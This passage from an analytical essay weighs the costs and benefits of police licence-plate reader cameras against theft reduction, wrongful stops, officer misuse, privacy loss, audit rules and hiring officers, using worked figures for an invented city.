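| Staff time on alerts | −$274,000 | −$274,000 | −$274,000 |
| Net, before errors and misuse | +$966,000 | +$196,000 | −$574,000 |

The city breaks even at 574,000 ÷ 14,000 = 41 thefts avoided, a fall of 4.1%. The fall in the middle column is close to the 5.2% fall relative to other property crime in the national study, but the resulting gain of $196,000 depends on the value assigned to each avoided theft. With Heaton's original $9,533 instead of $14,000, the break-even number rises to 60 thefts and the gain becomes a loss of about $50,000.

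The staff cost could also be much higher. Garry's List (2026), an advocacy site, reports that Oakland's cameras produced more than 210,000 alerts for stolen plates and vehicles in six months, about 1,150 a day. Spending one officer-hour on each would take about 144 eight-hour shifts a day. Many alerts were probably repeat sightings of the same cars, but Oakland's police said they could not keep up while also handling priority calls.

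The table omits some possible benefits, such as a reduction in violent crime, which the national study did not examine. Heaton estimates that a murder costs about $9.1 million, or about $14 million today, so preventing one murder every ten years would add $1.4 million a year, more than the total gain in the first column. A buyer should list any such benefit on a separate line, with the evidence for it, because a small, speculative effect on homicide can make almost any system look worthwhile.

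### Whose costs and benefits

Hawken (2017), in *Quantifying Benefits of Recovering a Stolen Vehicle and Apprehending the Perpetrator*, warns that the choice of perspective can change whether the result is positive or negative. A taxpayer perspective counts only money that public budgets spend or save, while a social perspective also counts victims' losses.

The Auto Wire (2026) quotes an estimate by McCollister and colleagues in which the justice system bears $3,867 of the $10,534 tangible cost of a vehicle theft, or 37%. At that share, preventing 110 thefts in the invented city saves taxpayers about $565,000, slightly less than the $574,000 they spend, although residents as a whole gain almost $1 million. In the British figures, police and courts bear only 11% of the cost, so taxpayers would lose about $400,000. These savings are mostly police time freed for other work, which the city can't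 use to pay the supplier.

### Costs that resist pricing

The most visible harm is wrongful stops. According to Reason Foundation, the Institute for Justice has documented at least 31 cases in which police stopped innocent drivers because of plate-reader errors, sometimes holding them at gunpoint or jailing them. Cameras misread the plate in only about a third of these cases. Most of the others came from human error, such as an officer entering the wrong information, which better cameras would not have prevented.

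There are probably more cases than have been documented. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* describes an audit that found Los Angeles police had improperly investigated 161 people in two months after plate readers flagged their cars. At the same rate per resident, the invented city would have about 125 cases a year. These cases would cancel the gain from an 11% fall in thefts if each did $7,700 of harm, and the gain from a 5.5% fall if each did $1,600. Some may be brief checks that delay the driver by a few minutes, but a driver held at gunpoint suffers much more.

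Officers also misuse the searches. Mourtgos and Adams, writing in City Journal, cite a Washington Post count of at least 50 police officers accused of or charged with misusing plate-reader networks, in some cases to stalk wives and ex-girlfriends. One police chief in Georgia ran his ex-girlfriend's plates about 600 times. Mourtgos and Adams say their study cannot measure how often this happens or how much it harms the women. In an older case, a former Minnesota officer received over $1 million in settlements after about 100 colleagues looked up her driving licence record more than 400 times. One such case would cancel the invented city's gain for the year, even with an 11% fall in thefts.

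Lawful searches can also do harm. Reason Foundation describes deputies who had good reason to stop a Wisconsin man, because he had an outstanding warrant, but then cited his trips to Michigan, where marijuana is legal, as grounds for searching his car. In Colorado, an officer issued a woman a summons for stealing a package because a camera had correctly recorded her truck in the area. He declined to look at her dashcam footage, and she spent two weeks assembling evidence before the department dropped the case.

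Nobody has a good estimate of what the loss of privacy is worth in dollars, but an evaluator can work out how large it would have to be to cancel the gain. The $966,000 gain is about $1.90 per resident per year, and the $196,000 gain is about 38 cents. If residents would on average pay more than the gain per resident to keep their movements out of a police database, the cameras are not worth having. Some residents would pay nothing and others a great deal, so a council could reasonably ask them how much they would pay.

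The average effect also doesn't show who benefits and who is harmed. Car owners and insurers receive most of the benefit, while the harm falls heavily on a few people, such as a driver whose plate someone mistyped or a woman whose former partner is a police officer and uses the system to track her. Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026) notes that some searches refer to a target's race or signs of political affiliation. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) connects residents' growing concern to the federal crackdown on immigration. Police forces elsewhere can search a city's camera data if the city shares it, and the cameras also record visitors, who have no vote on the contract.

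A council can report these harms beside the net figure, for example as the number of wrongful stops, the share of searches without a case number, and the neighbourhoods where both occur. Including the harms in the net figure at a guessed price would hide them.

### Whether rules can contain the harm

Supporters of plate readers argue that the risk of misuse is manageable because each search leaves a record. Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, proposes keeping data for at most 30 days, restricting access, having supervisors approve searches, and punishing abuse. Mourtgos and Adams would add regular audits by an outside body. The FBI has long audited users of its own databases and can revoke their access. Outside audits of plate readers have found violations. In 2025, an Illinois audit showed that police data was going to federal immigration agents in breach of state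 law. Mourtgos and Adams also point out that the safeguards can substitute for one another. Deleting data quickly leaves less to misuse, and a city that lets few people search its data can keep it for longer.

Critics reply that the people under scrutiny often control the safeguards. Mourtgos and Adams themselves supply much of the evidence. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal-affairs detective, whose job included investigating a colleague's misuse of the system, with running 20 improper searches of his own. In one Missouri city, officers explained 85% of their searches with a single word, and fewer than 3% of searches were linked to a criminal case. An auditor can't tell from such a log which searches were legitimate.

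Rules about sharing are also easy to evade. Flock paused federal agencies' direct access in 2025, but agents could still ask a local police force to run the search, as the lawyer Michael Soyfer pointed out in the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access* (2025). He considers further abuses inevitable without strict limits on data and a warrant requirement. The Independent Institute, a California think tank, holds that no network is satisfactory until rules on privacy and accountability are in place.

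The main disagreement is over what the harm is. If it is officers breaking the rules, better logs and outside auditors should reduce it, although no one seems to have measured by how much. If it is the ability to reconstruct anyone's movements, audits don't help, because the Wisconsin search would have passed one. Only limiting the data or requiring a judge's approval before a search addresses that.

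A warrant rule might reduce the benefit of plate readers less than this dispute suggests. The Institute for Justice's model law requires a warrant only for a vehicle's movements more than 24 hours before the search, with exceptions for reported stolen vehicles and emergencies. The measured benefit is in vehicle theft, and the exceptions would largely preserve it. The rule would mainly restrict investigations of other crimes, where the benefit is still unproven. Audits are also comparatively cheap. A half-time auditor at $75,000 a year would add about five thefts to the break-even number.

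### The same money spent on officers

An officer who works 2,000 hours a year at $75 an hour costs $150,000. The $300,000 subscription would therefore pay for two officers, and the hours spent on alerts are worth almost two more, for a total of 3.8. To match an 11% fall in thefts, each of these officers would have to prevent about $400,000 worth of crime a year, or $270,000 in 2010 prices.

Heaton estimates the yearly value of one additional officer in 22 cities, from $124,000 in Madison, Wisconsin, to $859,000 in Tulsa, Oklahoma. In 17 of the 22, the value is above $270,000, so officers would be worth more than the cameras. If the cameras cut thefts by only 5.5%, officers would be worth more everywhere except Madison. The comparison is rough because Heaton's estimates count all the serious crime that officers prevent, while the estimate for cameras counts only vehicle theft. An officer may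 also have less crime to prevent today, since the national robbery rate fell from 119 per 100,000 people in 2010 to 49 in 2025. Patrols also lead to wrongful stops, and in Bogotá they may have pushed property crime onto other streets.

The case for investigators depends on how many more cars the thieves they catch would have stolen. The 3.8 investigators would have to prevent 110 thefts, or about 29 each. An investigator could do that by catching ten people a year who would each have stolen three more cars. That is plausible where a few prolific thieves steal most of the cars, and unlikely where most thieves steal only one. A higher arrest rate may not deter other thieves much. Hawken cites a study of serious young offenders who were deterred only once they thought their risk of arrest had reached 30% to 40%, and police clear less than a tenth of vehicle thefts by arrest.

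The benefit of adding cameras also depends on how many officers are available to respond, and vice versa. A city like Oakland, which already has more alerts than it can answer, would probably gain more from another officer than from another camera, while the opposite might be true in a city with spare officers.

### The next city to buy

An average over past adopters may be wrong for the next one. According to Flock Safety, the 11% fall was concentrated in places that had the most vehicle theft before the cameras arrived. Some of that pattern may be regression to the mean, but suppose it is real:

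| Invented adopters | Thefts without cameras | Thefts avoided | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-theft city | 1,600 | 220 | −13.75% |
| Low-theft city | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| Both together | 2,000 | 220 | −11% |

The 11% is correct for the two cities together but not for either one. Another low-theft city that relied on it would expect to avoid 44 thefts but would avoid none.

Even if the percentage effect carries over, it may avoid fewer thefts. The agencies in the national study adopted between 2017 and 2023, and the national rate of vehicle theft fell by 38.8% between 2023 and 2025. If the invented city followed that trend, it had about 1,630 thefts in 2023, and an 11% reduction that year would have avoided about 180. The subscription price stays the same as thefts decline. If they fall to 600 during the contract, a 5.5% effect avoids only 33, and the $196,000 gain becomes a $112,000 loss.

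Small towns have less room for error. A town of 20,000 people at the national rate has about 39 thefts a year, and an 11% fall would avoid about four, worth $61,000 in total. Ten cameras and one officer-hour a day on alerts would cost $57,000 a year. If the effect were half as large, the town would lose about $27,000 a year.

A prospective buyer should therefore ask for the estimated effect among adopters with similar theft rates, cameras per resident and staffing, and check whether the interval still excludes the break-even figure. It should also ask what cameras nearby forces already have. If thieves already pass cameras in every neighbouring town, a new network may add little, although it could also close the last gap in coverage.

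If a single city with about 1,000 thefts a year bought the cameras for a year, it would probably miss an 11% effect and very probably miss a 5.5% effect. A group of similar cities could detect both if they agreed to start on different dates and pool their figures.
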